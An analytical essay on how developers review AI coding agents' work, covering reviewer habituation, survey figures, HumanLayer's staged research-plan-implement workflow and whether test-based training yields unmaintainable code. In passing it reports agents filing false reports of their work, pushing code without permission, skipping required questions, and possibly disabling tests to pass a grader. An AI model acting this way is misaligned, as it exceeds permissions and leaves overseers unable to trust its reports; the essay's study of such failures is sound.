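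An agent's explanation may not help either. The research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* suggests that explanations can increase over-reliance, and reduce it only when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task yourself. If this applies to code, three fluent paragraphs about a fix could make a reviewer rely on the agent too much, while a test the reviewer can run with and without the fix could help. People also relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. A reviewer could do something similar by reading the change before the summary. Whether explanations help people review code seems unsettled, but *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* outlines an experiment in which developers would review agents' changes with no added context, with the original prompt, with a short rationale or with the full record of the session, and the researchers would count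 the bugs they find.

Tests get less attention than the code they check. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) found that 74% of reviewers' initial focus was on production code. GitHub reviewers who did comment on tests tended to discuss formatting and names, while reviewers on Gerrit, which has stricter rules about reviewing code before it is merged, were more likely to question the logic. This research isn't about agents, but their work is open to the same weakness. A reviewer who sees that a test exists and passes may not notice which case it leaves out.

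Reviewers may also relax with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. Between their earliest and latest reviews, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The pull requests hadn't become smaller, and approval of human pull requests fell in the same projects over the same period. Reviewers may have stopped looking as hard, or they may have learned to give agents better instructions and so had less to complain about. Telling these apart would require a count of the bugs that got through, which the analysis doesn't include.

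### What developers say about their checking

The most widely quoted figure on unchecked AI code comes from a survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools. In covering the survey, ITPro reported that fewer than half of developers review AI-generated code before committing it, and TechRadar's *Devs don't trust AI code* ran under a headline about developers who don't check. Sonar stated the result more carefully in its press release, which said that only 48% *always* check.

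Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) gives the full answers. In October 2025, 1,149 developers responded to the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it":

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Completely agree | 48% |
| Somewhat agree | 27% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 11% |
| Somewhat disagree | 11% |
| Completely disagree | 3% |

Three-quarters of developers agreed at least somewhat that they always check AI code before committing it, and only 14% disagreed. Those who only somewhat agreed probably meant that they usually check. The survey therefore supports the claim that about half of developers sometimes commit AI code without checking it, but not that half don't check.

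The other headline figure, that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI code to work correctly, has the same problem. It includes everyone who didn't completely agree that they trust it, even those who somewhat agreed. A more useful result is that 61% agreed that AI often produces code that "looks correct but isn't reliable". Sonar's customers are likely to be people who worry about this, and Sonar benefits if more people do.

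Developers also say they are stricter with agents than with people. In the survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues, 61% said they require more evidence for AI-written pull requests. 44% said they would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts at the end of a review, compared with 19% for a change written by a person.

Survey answers are better evidence of what developers think they should do than of what they do, and records of actual reviews are less flattering, or at least less clear. Butler and colleagues found that reviewers were no harsher on code with an AI label, and *Habituation at the Gate* found that reviewers approved more of agents' work over time. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), only 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent pull requests (22%) had any review comments. He and colleagues, however, found slightly more comments on AI-labelled pull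 requests at the company they studied. These studies cover different people in different settings, and a lack of comments doesn't prove that nobody read the code.

### Whether human-written code is any better

Defenders of automated merging can fairly reply that people have always done these things too. Programmers fix symptoms instead of causes, test only the easy case, copy code they should have reused, and say that something works when they have changed it since they last tested it. The evidence partly supports this reply, though few studies compare how often people and agents do these things.

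METR's maintainers rejected 32% of the human patches, all of which a project had previously accepted, and half to two-thirds of the agents' test-passing patches. This gap overstates how much worse agents are, because the human patches had already been through review and the agents' were first drafts. A fair test would need human first drafts too, and METR warns against reading its figures as a head-to-head comparison.

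*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) found more high-risk security vulnerabilities, unused code and leftover debugging in code from ChatGPT and two other models than in human-written code. The human code was more complex and had more maintainability problems. All three models are well behind current ones.

Projects also don't clearly neglect agents' work more than people's, as the comparison by Duma and colleagues showed. However, in projects with pull requests from both, 25% of the reviewed pull requests from people had only human reviewers, compared with 8% of those from agents. Yang and colleagues didn't examine any reports written by people, so their work can't show whether their 37% figure for false reports is unusually high.

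When agents write the explanations of code changes, a detailed explanation is no longer evidence that the contributor was careful. Suppose half of a project's contributors are careful, and 80% of them write a detailed explanation of their changes, compared with 20% of the careless ones. A reviewer who sees a detailed explanation can then be 80% sure that the contributor was careful. Once every contributor has an agent that writes one, the reviewer can be only 50% sure, even if the explanations are better than before.

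The same thing happens to other signs of care that used to cost a person time.

| Sign | What it used to suggest | What a reviewer can ask for instead |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy code with sensible names | The author had reread it | Whether it uses the functions the project already has |
| A detailed description | The author understood the change | The author's answer about a case the description leaves out |
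| Many passing tests | The author had thought about what could go wrong | A test that fails without the fix, and a list of untested cases |
| "I ran the tests" | Someone had staked their reputation on it | The project's own test results for the final version |
| Quick replies to comments | Someone would be around to look after the code | The name of the person who will maintain it |

Reviewers already seem to be making some of these adjustments, by their own account. The practitioners in *Plausible Is Not Enough* were less willing to accept test coverage as sufficient evidence when an AI had written the change. For AI changes, 55% said working through the critical cases themselves would be enough, compared with 29% for human changes. They were also about twice as likely to pause a review of an AI change because it wasn't clear who was responsible for the code (29% against 15%).

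These substitutes take more of the reviewer's time than glancing at a neat description. Working through the critical cases of a 2,000-line change can take hours, and by then the agent may have built all of it on a misunderstanding from its first few steps.

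## How does staged review of research, plan and implementation work?

In staged review, a person approves the agent's research before the agent writes a plan, the plan before it writes code, and then the code itself. Dex Horthy published the best-known version, now called "research, plan, implement" (RPI), in August 2025. His company, HumanLayer, sells software for running it, and most of the published detail comes from him or the company.

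### The original three stages

| Stage | What the agent produces | What the person checks |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A file on how the relevant code works now, with file names and line numbers, and perhaps the likely cause of a bug | Whether the account is true and covers the right parts of the program |
| Plan | A file listing each change in order, the files and snippets it affects, and how to test each step | Whether this is the right change in the right place, and whether the tests would show that it works |
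| Implementation | Code and tests, written one phase of the plan at a time | Whether each phase works before the next one begins |

Horthy follows the three stages loosely. He sometimes skips the research and sometimes needs several rounds of it. He used to rely on the plan instead of reading all the code, but he told Heavybit in *The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy* that he has since moved away from that position.

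The agent has to research the code even if documentation already exists. Horthy (2025) says in *No Vibes Allowed* that documentation for a large codebase either leaves out important details or grows so long that reading it uses up much of the agent's capacity. It also goes out of date when developers change the code and forget to update it. A research file describes only the code that matters for the task, as it is on the day the file is written.

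Each stage starts in a new session, where the agent has the previous stage's file but not the conversation that produced it, because a model's work gets worse as its context window fills. Huntley restarts his agents for the same reason. Horthy's August post recommends using 40% to 60% of the window. In a talk that month, transcribed in Learning Library's *Context Engineering*, he said his team tries to stay under 40%. Dietert's *Slop is a Skill Issue*, slides by an engineer at the financial technology company Mercury, suggests 50%. These are rules of thumb, and Horthy says the right figure depends on the model and the task.

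A fresh start also gets rid of false leads. Horthy ranks wrong information as the worst problem in a context window, ahead of missing information and clutter. If an agent has spent half an hour following the false lead that a bug is in the payment code, all that reasoning is still in its window when it writes the plan. A new agent gets only the conclusion that was written to the file. The reviewer reads the same file, so they can correct the new agent's starting point by editing a page or two of English.

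The drawback is that if the file contains a mistake, the new agent doesn't have the search results that might have cast doubt on it. The agent can look at the code again, but a claim stated confidently with a line number gives it little reason to. Microsoft's version, described in *Understanding the RPI Workflow*, also requires users to clear the context between stages, and it adds a separate review stage after the code is written.

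### Why an early mistake can cost more

Horthy's central argument is that earlier mistakes produce more bad code. A wrong line in a plan can lead to hundreds of wrong lines of code, and a wrong line in the research, such as a misunderstanding of how the program works, can lead to thousands. He concludes that people should spend their effort on the research and the plan first. These documents are also much shorter than the code, so a reviewer can read them more carefully in the same time.

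The argument also applies to what comes before research. AI That Works' *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (2025), the notes to an episode of a programming show that Horthy co-hosts, puts the project's instruction file and the prompts ahead of research in its list of where people should focus. Horthy said in the August talk that his team tests changes to these files for weeks before adopting them.

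Horthy gives no data for the "hundreds" and "thousands" of bad lines, which are best read as the most damage a mistake could do. A wrong sentence in the research for a 50-line change can't produce thousands of bad lines. Many wrong sentences produce none, because the plan never uses them or the agent notices the problem when it opens the file. The number of bad lines is also a poor measure of harm. StrongDM's example, `return true`, is one line that would let every user open every file.

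Still, the direction of the argument seems right, because later work builds on earlier work, so a mistake missed early can affect more of what follows. But Horthy's own cases give mixed evidence on whether people can find such mistakes by reading the documents.

### The BAML and Parquet cases

BAML is a programming language for building software on top of language models, with a codebase of about 300,000 lines of Rust. Horthy, who called himself "at best an amateur Rust dev", had never worked on BAML. He picked a fairly small bug from the project's list and asked Claude Code to research it. Claude concluded that the bug report was wrong and the code was fine. Horthy read the research, threw it away, and started again with more guidance.

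While the second attempt was running, Horthy got impatient and had the agent write a plan with no research. He then had it write another plan using the finished research, carried out both plans, and submitted a pull request for each the same night. By ten the next morning, a maintainer who didn't know about the experiment had approved the pull request based on research. Horthy closed the other. He thinks both would have worked, but that the research led to a fix in the best place, with tests that followed the project's conventions.

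This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in Horthy's account, but it covers one bug and he was the judge. It shows a person catching a false research document by reading it, but not the multiplication he describes. If he had believed the first document, the agent would have had nothing to fix and so would have written no bad code. The plan without research also seems to have produced a usable fix.

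A few weeks later, Horthy and Vaibhav, the chief executive of the company that makes BAML, spent seven hours adding two larger features. One lets a program cancel a running operation, and the other lets BAML run in a web browser. They spent three hours on research and plans and four on implementation, and produced 35,000 lines of code in two draft pull requests. Vaibhav estimated that each feature would have taken a senior engineer on his team three to five days.

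Taken at face value, that is 14 hours of two people's time in place of roughly 48 to 80 hours of one person's. The real saving must be smaller. The cancellation feature needed more work before the project merged it, and the browser feature was still open when Horthy published his post. He later pointed out that part of the 35,000 lines was generated code and "golden files", which store the output that tests expect. The 48 to 80 hours is also an estimate. Nobody tried building the same features with the same agent but without the stages, so we can't tell how much the stages contributed.

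Horthy and Blake Smith's attempt on Parquet Java, a library for reading and writing the Parquet file format for large tables of data, went badly. They spent seven hours trying to remove its dependency on Hadoop, an older data-processing system. The research hadn't covered enough of the chain of dependencies, and it rested on the mistaken assumption that they could move certain pieces of code without bringing Hadoop along. They eventually went back to a whiteboard.

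The Parquet case illustrates the argument for staged review better than the BAML bug does, because here a false assumption in the research wrecked the work built on it. It also shows the limits of staged review, since two experienced engineers worked on the task all day and didn't catch the mistake in time. Horthy attributes this to neither of them being an expert in the codebase, and says a team probably needs at least one. A research document is easy to read, but a reviewer may need to know the codebase already to judge whether the document is correct.

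Horthy also reports that his team of three produced two to three times as much after an uncomfortable eight-week transition. An intern submitted ten pull requests on his eighth day, and the team's bill for Anthropic's Opus models was about $12,000 a month. In August 2025 the team lost two weeks to a single timing bug. Horthy deserves some credit for including the failures, but all of these claims come from a vendor who chose the tasks, did the work and judged the outcome, and his August post also announced a product.

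### One feature through the current workflow

HumanLayer has since divided the planning into smaller steps, partly because agents following its long planning prompt sometimes skipped the discussion of design options, according to ZenML's *LLMOps database*. HumanLayer's *Skills and workflows reference* gives the current order as research questions, research, a design discussion, a structure outline, implementation and a pull request. The outline now serves most of the purpose of the earlier detailed plan, which HumanLayer's product page, *The Multiplayer Coding Agent Workspace*, still lists before the code but the documentation presents as an older option.

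Suppose the online shop wants to let customers correct their delivery address after paying. In the spring, the shop moved most of its stock to an outside warehouse, and an hourly job now sends the warehouse all newly paid orders. The shop's own staff still pack fragile items, using a packing screen that prints the labels. The developer who launches the agent joined in the summer and has seen only the packing screen.

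The agent first turns the request into questions about the existing program: where does the shop store an order's address, what uses the address after payment, and how does the shop calculate delivery charges? It shouldn't ask "Where should the edit button go?" because that assumes a solution. HumanLayer doesn't pause for approval at this step. A reviewer who looked anyway would find nothing wrong with these questions.

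A new session then answers the questions. By default it reads them but not the original request, and it records only how the code behaves now. HumanLayer's *How workflow phases fit together* says this lets reviewers correct the facts before anyone builds a design on them. Hiding the request probably also helps keep the account neutral, since an agent that doesn't know what the shop wants can't slant its description to make the feature look easy.

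In this case the agent searches for the word "address" and misses the hourly job, which sends the whole order without naming the address. The research document therefore contains this sentence: "After payment, only the packing screen reads the delivery address (`packing/labels.py`, line 41)."

The developer opens line 41, finds that the packing screen does read the address, and approves the document. But no line number can show that only the packing screen reads it. A colleague who remembered the move to the warehouse would have spotted the mistake within a minute, and correcting it would have taken one comment and another search.

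When HumanLayer's "auto-advance" setting is on, the software can go from questions to research to the design discussion without anyone approving the research, although HumanLayer tells users to review each document. It always waits for a person after the design and again after the outline. If mistakes in research do the most damage, it is strange that the first compulsory stop comes so late.

In the design discussion, the agent reads the request and the research together. It describes the current state and the desired state, then lists options and open questions. For example, it asks whether customers should be able to change the address until staff print the label or for 30 minutes after payment. HumanLayer keeps each such decision open until the person settles it, so the agent can't choose for the shop without asking.

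The developer sees a reasonable question about customer service, and both options take the false sentence for granted. The developer chooses "until staff print the label" because it gives customers more time. But the shop's staff never print labels for goods in the outside warehouse, so customers could change the address on those orders after the parcel had arrived. A colleague who dealt with the warehouse would probably object as soon as he read the options.

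The structure outline then divides the work into vertical slices, each a small part of the feature that works from end to end. The alternative is to work in horizontal layers, with all the database changes first, then the server code, then the web page, which leaves nothing to try until the last layer is done. HumanLayer's example of an early slice returns made-up data through the whole path, and a later slice connects the same path to real data. The outline for the shop has three slices:

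1. A customer can replace the address on a paid order with another in the same country. Check: change an address and look for the new one on the packing screen.
2. A customer can choose an address in another country, and the shop adjusts the delivery charge. Check: compare the new totals with the price list.
3. The shop emails the customer to confirm the change. Check: change an address and read the email.

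The first check looks sensible and will pass, but it stops at a screen that has nothing to do with most parcels. If the developer instead checked which address the warehouse has, the mistake would show up at the end of the first slice. It is useful to ask where the end is for any slice described as end-to-end.

By this point, correcting the research alone might not be enough, because HumanLayer's workflow follows the later document when two conflict. The exception is how the program works today, for which it relies on the live code. The developer would also have to change the deadline in the design and the checks in the outline. Feedback on the outline changes only that document and never starts the coding, so the developer has time to make these corrections.

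The agent writes the first slice, about 150 lines. It runs the automated checks, lists what a person should try by hand, and waits. The developer sees a working page, passing tests and a tidy set of changes, and finds the new address on the packing screen. Nothing in the changed lines looks wrong, because the conflict is with the hourly job, which is in a file the agent hasn't changed. The developer approves the slice, the agent commits it, and they repeat these steps twice.

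Finally, the agent compares all 800 lines with the earlier documents. It finds no discrepancy, because the code does exactly what the outline describes, and it opens the pull request. HumanLayer adds a walkthrough to help reviewers when a change has at least 300 lines across at least five files. But when the first customer corrects the address on an ordinary order, the customer gets a confirmation email and the parcel still goes to the old address.

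Fewer lines are bad than Horthy's argument implies. The shop would keep the code for the address form, the delivery charges and the email. It needs a different deadline and a way to tell the warehouse about changes, perhaps 200 lines in all. It also needs to find the missing parcels, and that work isn't included in a count of lines.

### Which tasks skip stages

HumanLayer advises users to choose the shortest workflow that gives them the review they need.

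| Workflow | Suitable tasks | Steps before coding |
|---|---|---|
| Oneshot | A change of wording, a small script, a bug with a clear cause | None |
| RPI | A change that needs research and one design discussion | Questions, research, design discussion, outline |
| PRD-Oriented | A large feature whose product and technical designs need separate approval | Questions, research, product design, technical design, outline |
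| Freeform | Work that doesn't need fixed stages | The user decides |

Research, plan, implement (RPI) is the default workflow. HumanLayer sells staged review, but in its cheat sheet it puts about 40% of tasks under Oneshot, which sends work straight to the agent. It doesn't explain where that figure comes from.

In the PRD-Oriented workflow, a person first approves a product requirements document, which defines the problem, the measure of success and what the user will see. They then approve the technical design in two parts. System design covers how the components fit together, including the database tables and their queries. Reading a table next to its query can reveal, for example, that the query will be slow. Program design covers the files, data types and functions that call one another. Horthy (2026), in *Harness Engineering is not Enough*, argues that developers neglect program design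 because they assume an agent can manage the rest once the overall architecture is right. A team can skip the product document for work that users never see, such as a big reorganisation of the code.

Users can also keep the stages and drop the pauses. HumanLayer's example command tells the agent to build every slice and let the user check at the end. In the address example, the developer would still have approved the design and the outline, but would first try the feature after 800 lines instead of 150.

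Horthy's guidance is similar to HumanLayer's table. To change the colour of a button, he would just ask the agent. He would write a short plan first for a small feature, and add research for work that spans several codebases. Dietert, who teaches the workflow and thanks HumanLayer in his slides, agrees that the three stages are sometimes overkill. Microsoft's *Why the RPI Workflow Works* says that the first attempt will feel slower, but that the process will feel natural by the third feature.

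It is hard to tell in advance whether a task is small. The expired discount code would have been an obvious candidate for Oneshot, but the agent's fix was still wrong. A developer choosing a workflow has to guess how much could go wrong before anyone has investigated, and the guess will be least accurate for parts of the program that nobody on the team knows well.

### When a stage is worth the reviewer's time

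A simple calculation makes the guess more explicit. Reviewing a document saves time on average if

p × d × L > c.

Here p is the chance that the document contains a serious mistake, d is the chance that the reviewer spots it, L is the number of hours saved by finding it now instead of later, and c is the number of hours the review takes.

If p is 0.15, d is 0.6 and L is 8 hours, the expected saving is 0.15 × 0.6 × 8 = 0.72 hours, or about 43 minutes, so a 20-minute review is worth doing but a one-hour review isn't. These numbers, like all those below, are only illustrative, and other kinds of task give very different answers.

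| Task | p | d | L (hours) | Longest review that pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium feature, reviewer knows the code | 0.15 | 0.6 | 8 | 43 minutes |
| The same feature, reviewer new to the code | 0.15 | 0.1 | 8 | 7 minutes |
| Small fix with a clear cause | 0.05 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 minutes |
| Large change to tangled code, expert reviewer | 0.4 | 0.6 | 40 | 9.6 hours |

The Parquet case and the address example roughly fit the second row. The stakes were high enough to justify a review, but the reviewer had little chance of seeing the problem. Finding someone who knew the code or the warehouse would have helped more than spending longer on the document.

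L is the easiest of the four to overestimate, because it depends on what would happen without the review. If the developer would have caught the warehouse mistake in the design discussion anyway, catching it in the research saves perhaps half an hour rather than eight hours. Each review also leaves fewer mistakes for the next one to catch. In the first row, reviewing the research catches 60% of serious mistakes, which cuts the chance that one remains from 15% to 6%. Reviewing the design for the same mistakes then saves only 0.06 × 0.6 × 8 hours, or about 17 minutes. The true saving is probably smaller, since a mistake missed in one review is likely to be hard to see. The design is still worth reviewing because it can contain new mistakes.

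HumanLayer's cheat sheet claims that 30 minutes of planning saves hours of review. If d is 0.6 and L is 8, a half-hour review breaks even when about one document in ten contains a serious mistake. That rate is plausible for a medium-sized feature, but neither HumanLayer nor Horthy has published one.

Reviewing a plan can also make the later code review faster, even if it finds no mistakes, and the formula leaves this out. Horthy pointed out in his 2026 talk that teams planned together long before AI, partly so that they could review the code faster once they had agreed on the approach. If reading the plan saves s hours of code review each time, the condition becomes p × d × L + s > c. An s of 0.4 would bring the total in the first row to 1.12 hours, so the one-hour review would save more time than it takes. The benefit Horthy values most, keeping up with how the program is changing, is harder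 to convert into hours.

The calculation also leaves out time spent waiting for review. The title of apenwarr (2026) gives a rule of thumb, *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower*, and staged review adds several layers. If the developer who launched the agent approves each document, nobody has to wait for a colleague, but nobody else checks the developer's assumptions. Suppose this developer would catch 30% of serious mistakes, and a colleague's reading would raise the total to 60%. With p at 0.15 and L at 8, the colleague would save an average of 0.36 hours, or about 22 minutes. A 20-minute reading would save barely more time than it takes, so it isn't worth holding up the work until the next day. For the large change in the last row of the table, the same colleague would save almost five hours.

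## Does approving the plan replace reading the code?

If a reviewer could approve a 200-line plan and skip reading the 2,000 lines of code that follow, most of the review queue would disappear. HumanLayer worked roughly this way in 2025, but Horthy now tells people to read the code.

### How HumanLayer changed its mind

HumanLayer went "full lights off" in July 2025, meaning that agents wrote the code and nobody read it. Horthy (2026) described this in *Why Software Factories Fail*, a June 2026 conference talk that also circulates as *Harness Engineering is not Enough*.

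Dex Horthy's post at the end of August described the more cautious approach of relying on plans and tests. He also wrote there that the research-plan-implement workflow probably wasn't right for most teams. About 10,000 people downloaded his company's prompts anyway, according to ZenML's *Evolving AI Coding Agent Workflows from Research-Plan-Implement to CRISPY* (2026), a summary of one of his later talks.

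The two accounts are not quite consistent. Either the team went from reading nothing to reading plans and tests within a few weeks, or Horthy now uses "lights off" loosely for the arrangement he described in August. A failure would be direct evidence against relying on plans if the team was reading them, but little evidence about plans if it was reading nothing.

The trouble took months to appear. Horthy says that anyone who seriously tries working this way will meet at least one problem that the agent can't solve, however good the prompts and research. Somebody then has to search through code they stopped reading three months earlier, while the site is down and users are angry. He told Heavybit that his company threw out its open-source code in November and December and rebuilt it from scratch, because that was easier than fixing everything wrong with it. He calls this the end of his "don't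 read the code" cycle.

Horthy was still teaching the three stages in late 2025, when he gave his *No Vibes Allowed* talk. By 2026 the schedule for AI Engineer's Miami event listed a talk by him called *Everything We got Wrong About RPI*.

Much of the discarded code probably came from months when the team was approving plans, so this is the most direct evidence on the question. But Horthy gives no count of defects and doesn't say how carefully anyone read the plans. The team was using models from mid-2025. A very small start-up might also have rebuilt a young product for other reasons. Horthy has had something to sell throughout, but a vendor's admission that his widely copied advice was wrong is more credible than a claim that it worked.

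### What went wrong with reviewing plans

The August argument depended on plans being short, but plans grew longer as more engineers took up the method. ZenML puts a typical plan at about 1,000 lines, about as long as the code for the feature it describes.

| What the person reads | Its length | Code it leads to | Lines of code per line read |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan in Horthy's August example | 200 lines | 2,000 lines | 10 |
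| A typical plan later on | 1,000 lines | 1,000 lines | 1 |
| The design discussion that HumanLayer now prefers | 200 lines | 1,000 lines | 5 |

Plans tend to grow because both the agent and teammates read them. According to AI Engineer's account of the method, more detail can help the agent carry out a plan but make it harder for a teammate to read. Once a plan is as long as the code, it is better to review the code, since that is what customers will use. Unlike a plan, the code can also be run, and the compiler and tests have already removed some of its mistakes.

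The code also often differed from the plan, so reviewers who wanted to know what they were merging had to read both. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and the agent follows each one 97% of the time. It will follow all 20 only 54% of the time (0.97²⁰), so nearly half of approved plans would lead to code that departs from them somewhere. An agent can list the differences, but someone still has to decide which ones are improvements, since some are made because the plan turned out to be mistaken.

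*QRSPI*, a set of notes on HumanLayer's revised method, adds that a reviewer who didn't help write a plan has to go back to the code to verify it. This is awkward for staged review because the colleague most likely to notice the developer's false assumptions, like the one who remembered the shop's outside warehouse, also saves the least time by reading a finished plan.

The third problem was that agents skipped the questions they were supposed to ask users. HumanLayer's planning prompt contained at least 85 instructions, some of which told the agent to offer design options and get the user's opinion before writing anything. ZenML reports that agents went straight to a complete plan about half the time, while *QRSPI* says that about half of users got unusable plans. Both accounts are second-hand, so "half" is best read as "often". Users could prevent the problem by asking the agent to begin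 with its open questions and an outline, but they had to know to ask.

The likely cause was too many instructions. According to ZenML, Horthy cited research suggesting that leading models could reliably follow about 150 to 200 instructions at once, and the planning prompt was added to the coding agent's own instructions and tool descriptions.

When an agent skips a question, it hides a decision that the reviewer should be making. In the address example, the agent asked how long after payment customers could make a change. An agent that skipped this question would write something like "allow edits while `label_printed` is false" on line 412 of the plan, and a tired reviewer could approve that line without noticing that there had been a choice.

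Finally, ZenML reports that engineers who had put a lot of effort into reviewing a plan became attached to it, even when the code no longer followed it. This is an impression from working with users, not a measurement, but it is plausible, since someone who has spent an hour approving a plan has a reason to hope it was right.

HumanLayer responded by splitting the long prompt into several with fewer than 40 instructions each, and by moving the main approval to the shorter design discussion. That document also lists the existing patterns the agent plans to copy, because agents were finding outdated code and imitating it. If the shop has an old way of sending emails and a new one, a reviewer can point the agent to the new one before it writes any code. The next document is an outline of about two pages, compared with eight for a full plan. Dietert ends his slides on the method with "Please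 read the code", and engineers only spot-check the full plan so that they can save their close reading for the code.

So the documents remain, but their purpose is now to make reading every line feasible. Horthy thinks teams overwhelmed by pull requests mostly have too many bad ones. Even a change that needs only 20% of its code reworked sends the author and reviewer back to arguing about design.

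### What a reviewed plan leaves in the code

The engineer behind Tech Trenches describes in unusual detail how much a plan review catches. Claude Code did the coding for 17 pull requests, which covered about 50 files in two codebases. Before it wrote any code, two review agents critiqued its plan, one checking architecture and security and the other checking coding conventions. The engineer read the plan after the agents had approved it and usually found something still missing.

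The review agents found eight problems in the plan to redesign a chat page on their first pass, and four on a second pass with fresh context. Several would have taken a lot of work to fix later. For example, one change to the width of the page's content would have affected every user, although the redesign was meant only for visitors who hadn't logged in.

Reviewing the agent's code took four rounds, with seven problems found in the first, five more across the next two, and none in the fourth. Reviewers had already removed 12 problems from the plan, but the code still had at least 12 others. Most of these were too small to include in a plan, such as a button nested inside a link, style settings that nothing used, and a margin that shifted the page for every mobile user.

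A small mistake can still do harm. In another feature, which connected the chat to a real language model, reviewers fixed 18 issues in the plan before approving it. They also caught six faults that would have become production bugs, and at least the worst of these was in code the agent had just written. It let any user write to anyone else's chat by changing an identifier in the request. A plan that said "save the message to the chat" would have been correct, and the code would have lacked only a check on who owned the chat.

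The engineer counted 32 corrections after coding had begun, and none of the faults reached production. Some of the corrections were for problems with merges and automated checks rather than failures of planning. The agent also pushed code twice without permission, which no plan would have prevented. The engineer now requires the agent to ask before committing code, even if committing is part of the plan.

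This is one person's record, without a comparison group, and agents did most of the reviewing. It shows that reviewing the code found things that reviewing the plan had not, but not that a person must read the code. Another instance of the model that introduced the security hole caught it.

One incident does support human review. The code hid the "copy" button, along with the "like" and "dislike" buttons, from visitors who hadn't logged in. Both review agents defended this because such visitors were only supposed to read. The engineer pointed out that copying text changes nothing on the server, so there was no reason to forbid it. The model then fixed it in two lines.

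A more detailed plan could have specified the copy button and the ownership check. But a plan that specified every such detail would be about as long as the code and just as tedious to read. Horthy likewise tells people not to try to perfect the design on paper, because at that point they might as well write the code.

### Why unread code might get worse

Horthy's deeper claim is that models make a codebase less maintainable over time, meaning harder to change without breaking other parts, unless a person steers them. He thinks better tools around the model can't fix this because the problem comes from how companies train the model.

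He begins by describing that training in simplified form. The model attempts a programming problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in the successful attempts more likely. He illustrates the scoring with a task from SWE-bench Multilingual, a public benchmark. The task involves a bug in fastlane, a Ruby project that crashed because it didn't check for an empty value.

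1. The evaluator restores the project to its state before a human fixed the bug. It hides the human's fix, and the tests that go with it, from the model.
2. The agent tries to fix the bug, and the evaluator saves its changes.
3. The evaluator undoes any changes to the test files, in case the agent has disabled a test to make it pass.
4. It adds the hidden tests and runs them together with the old ones.
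5. The attempt scores one if every test passes and zero otherwise.

This procedure doesn't take marks off for bad design. Suppose a shop's agent writes a function that calculates delivery charges and returns zero if anything goes wrong. The tests pass, so the attempt gets full marks. A year later someone moves the price list, the function can't find it, and the shop starts delivering everything free without any warning. Horthy cites this kind of unnecessary error handling as an example of what test-based rewards produce.

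Bad design usually causes problems long after the training exercise has ended. By then it is hard to tell which of hundreds of earlier decisions caused them, so there is no score to feed back to the model. In Heavybit's interview, Horthy credits Addy Osmani with the point that maintainability has no fast oracle, meaning no quick way to get the right answer.

These costs can also build up. On a panel for Dev Interrupted's *Why software factories fail without humans* (2026), Horthy pointed out that a car stops affecting the factory once it has shipped, while every software change becomes part of the code that the next one builds on. If each careless change made all later changes 0.5% harder, nobody would notice the effect of a single change, and no training exercise would detect it. After 150 such changes, or five a day for six working weeks, the next one would be 2.1 times as hard (1.005¹⁵⁰).

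Few teams will care if an agent does the extra work and takes 21 minutes instead of ten. The danger is that agents will hit a problem they can't solve in code that no person knows, which Horthy says happened to him.

Horthy's argument has some weak steps. He uses public benchmarks to infer what companies reward, and admits that training inside the labs is partly hidden. He says that models have barely improved at keeping a codebase in good order, but METR's maintainers saw code quality improve from one Claude model to a later one. The maintainers judged single small patches, so their judgments don't refute him, but they suggest that models can learn some of what maintainers want.

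Horthy is also too quick to dismiss review agents. He argues that a model that knew what good code looked like would have written it in the first place. But people often recognise faults that they would have made themselves, and *Broken by Default* found that models can do the same with security flaws. Horthy accepts that review agents can raise the minimum standard, so the disagreement is over how much they can raise it. Security flaws may also be easier for a model to recognise than a design that will cause problems later.

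### Testing the claim

Horthy said he "cannot prove this", because no good benchmark measures how well a model maintains a codebase. He described three newer tests that come closer. SWE-Marathon sets very long tasks, such as copying every feature of Microsoft Excel. DeepSWE uses large tasks written for the benchmark, so that models can't have seen a published solution. FrontierCode involves several pull requests, penalises an agent whose tests also pass on the old code, and uses a model to judge whether the new code follows quality rules.

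These get at parts of the problem. In a long task, an agent's bad decisions have time to cause it trouble later, but an agent that knows all the requirements from the start can design for them. Real teams can't do this because they don't know all their requirements in advance. PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* quotes the paper on another benchmark, SlopCodeBench, as calling every design decision "a compromise with unknown future requirements".

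PostHog also quotes a better test from Horthy's written series on software factories, in which the agent learns the specification a piece at a time. An agent might first have to add discount codes to the shop, then limit each customer to one, then let a code apply only to certain products, then support other currencies. Each stage has its own tests. An agent that put the whole first version into the checkout page would find the later stages harder and start to fail them. Bad design would then show up as failed tests within hours, and companies could train models on those results.

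If tests like this work, they also weaken Horthy's argument, because the missing training signal would be an engineering problem that companies can solve. He doesn't deny this, and HumanLayer says it is developing better checks for software quality. He also made a testable prediction when he told Heavybit that GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable would produce "a ball of spaghetti" if given five features a day for six weeks. He cites no experiment that has tried this, and newer models have come out since.

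For evidence from real companies, Horthy relies on a 2026 report by Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work. It used two years of records from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. His slides give these changes associated with high AI adoption:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Review comments per pull request | +25% |
| Pull requests that skip review | +31.3% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
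| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |

The last figure is the most alarming and the hardest to accept. If incidents per month rose by 57.9% while incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half. Yet the report says output went up, and its two figures for bugs imply about 20% more pull requests per developer. The two incident figures can't both describe the same totals, though they may be averages over different teams or periods.

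The other figures are bad enough to take seriously, but they don't show what caused the increases. Teams that adopt AI heavily may also be growing fast or taking on harder work. Even if AI use is the cause, more bugs could come from skipped reviews or larger changes, without any decline in maintainability. To test Horthy's claim, we would want to track bugs month by month in codebases where agents' share of the work and the amount of human review stayed constant. Faros AI's figure for bugs per developer rose from 9% in its 2025 report to 54%, but AI adoption was changing over the same period.

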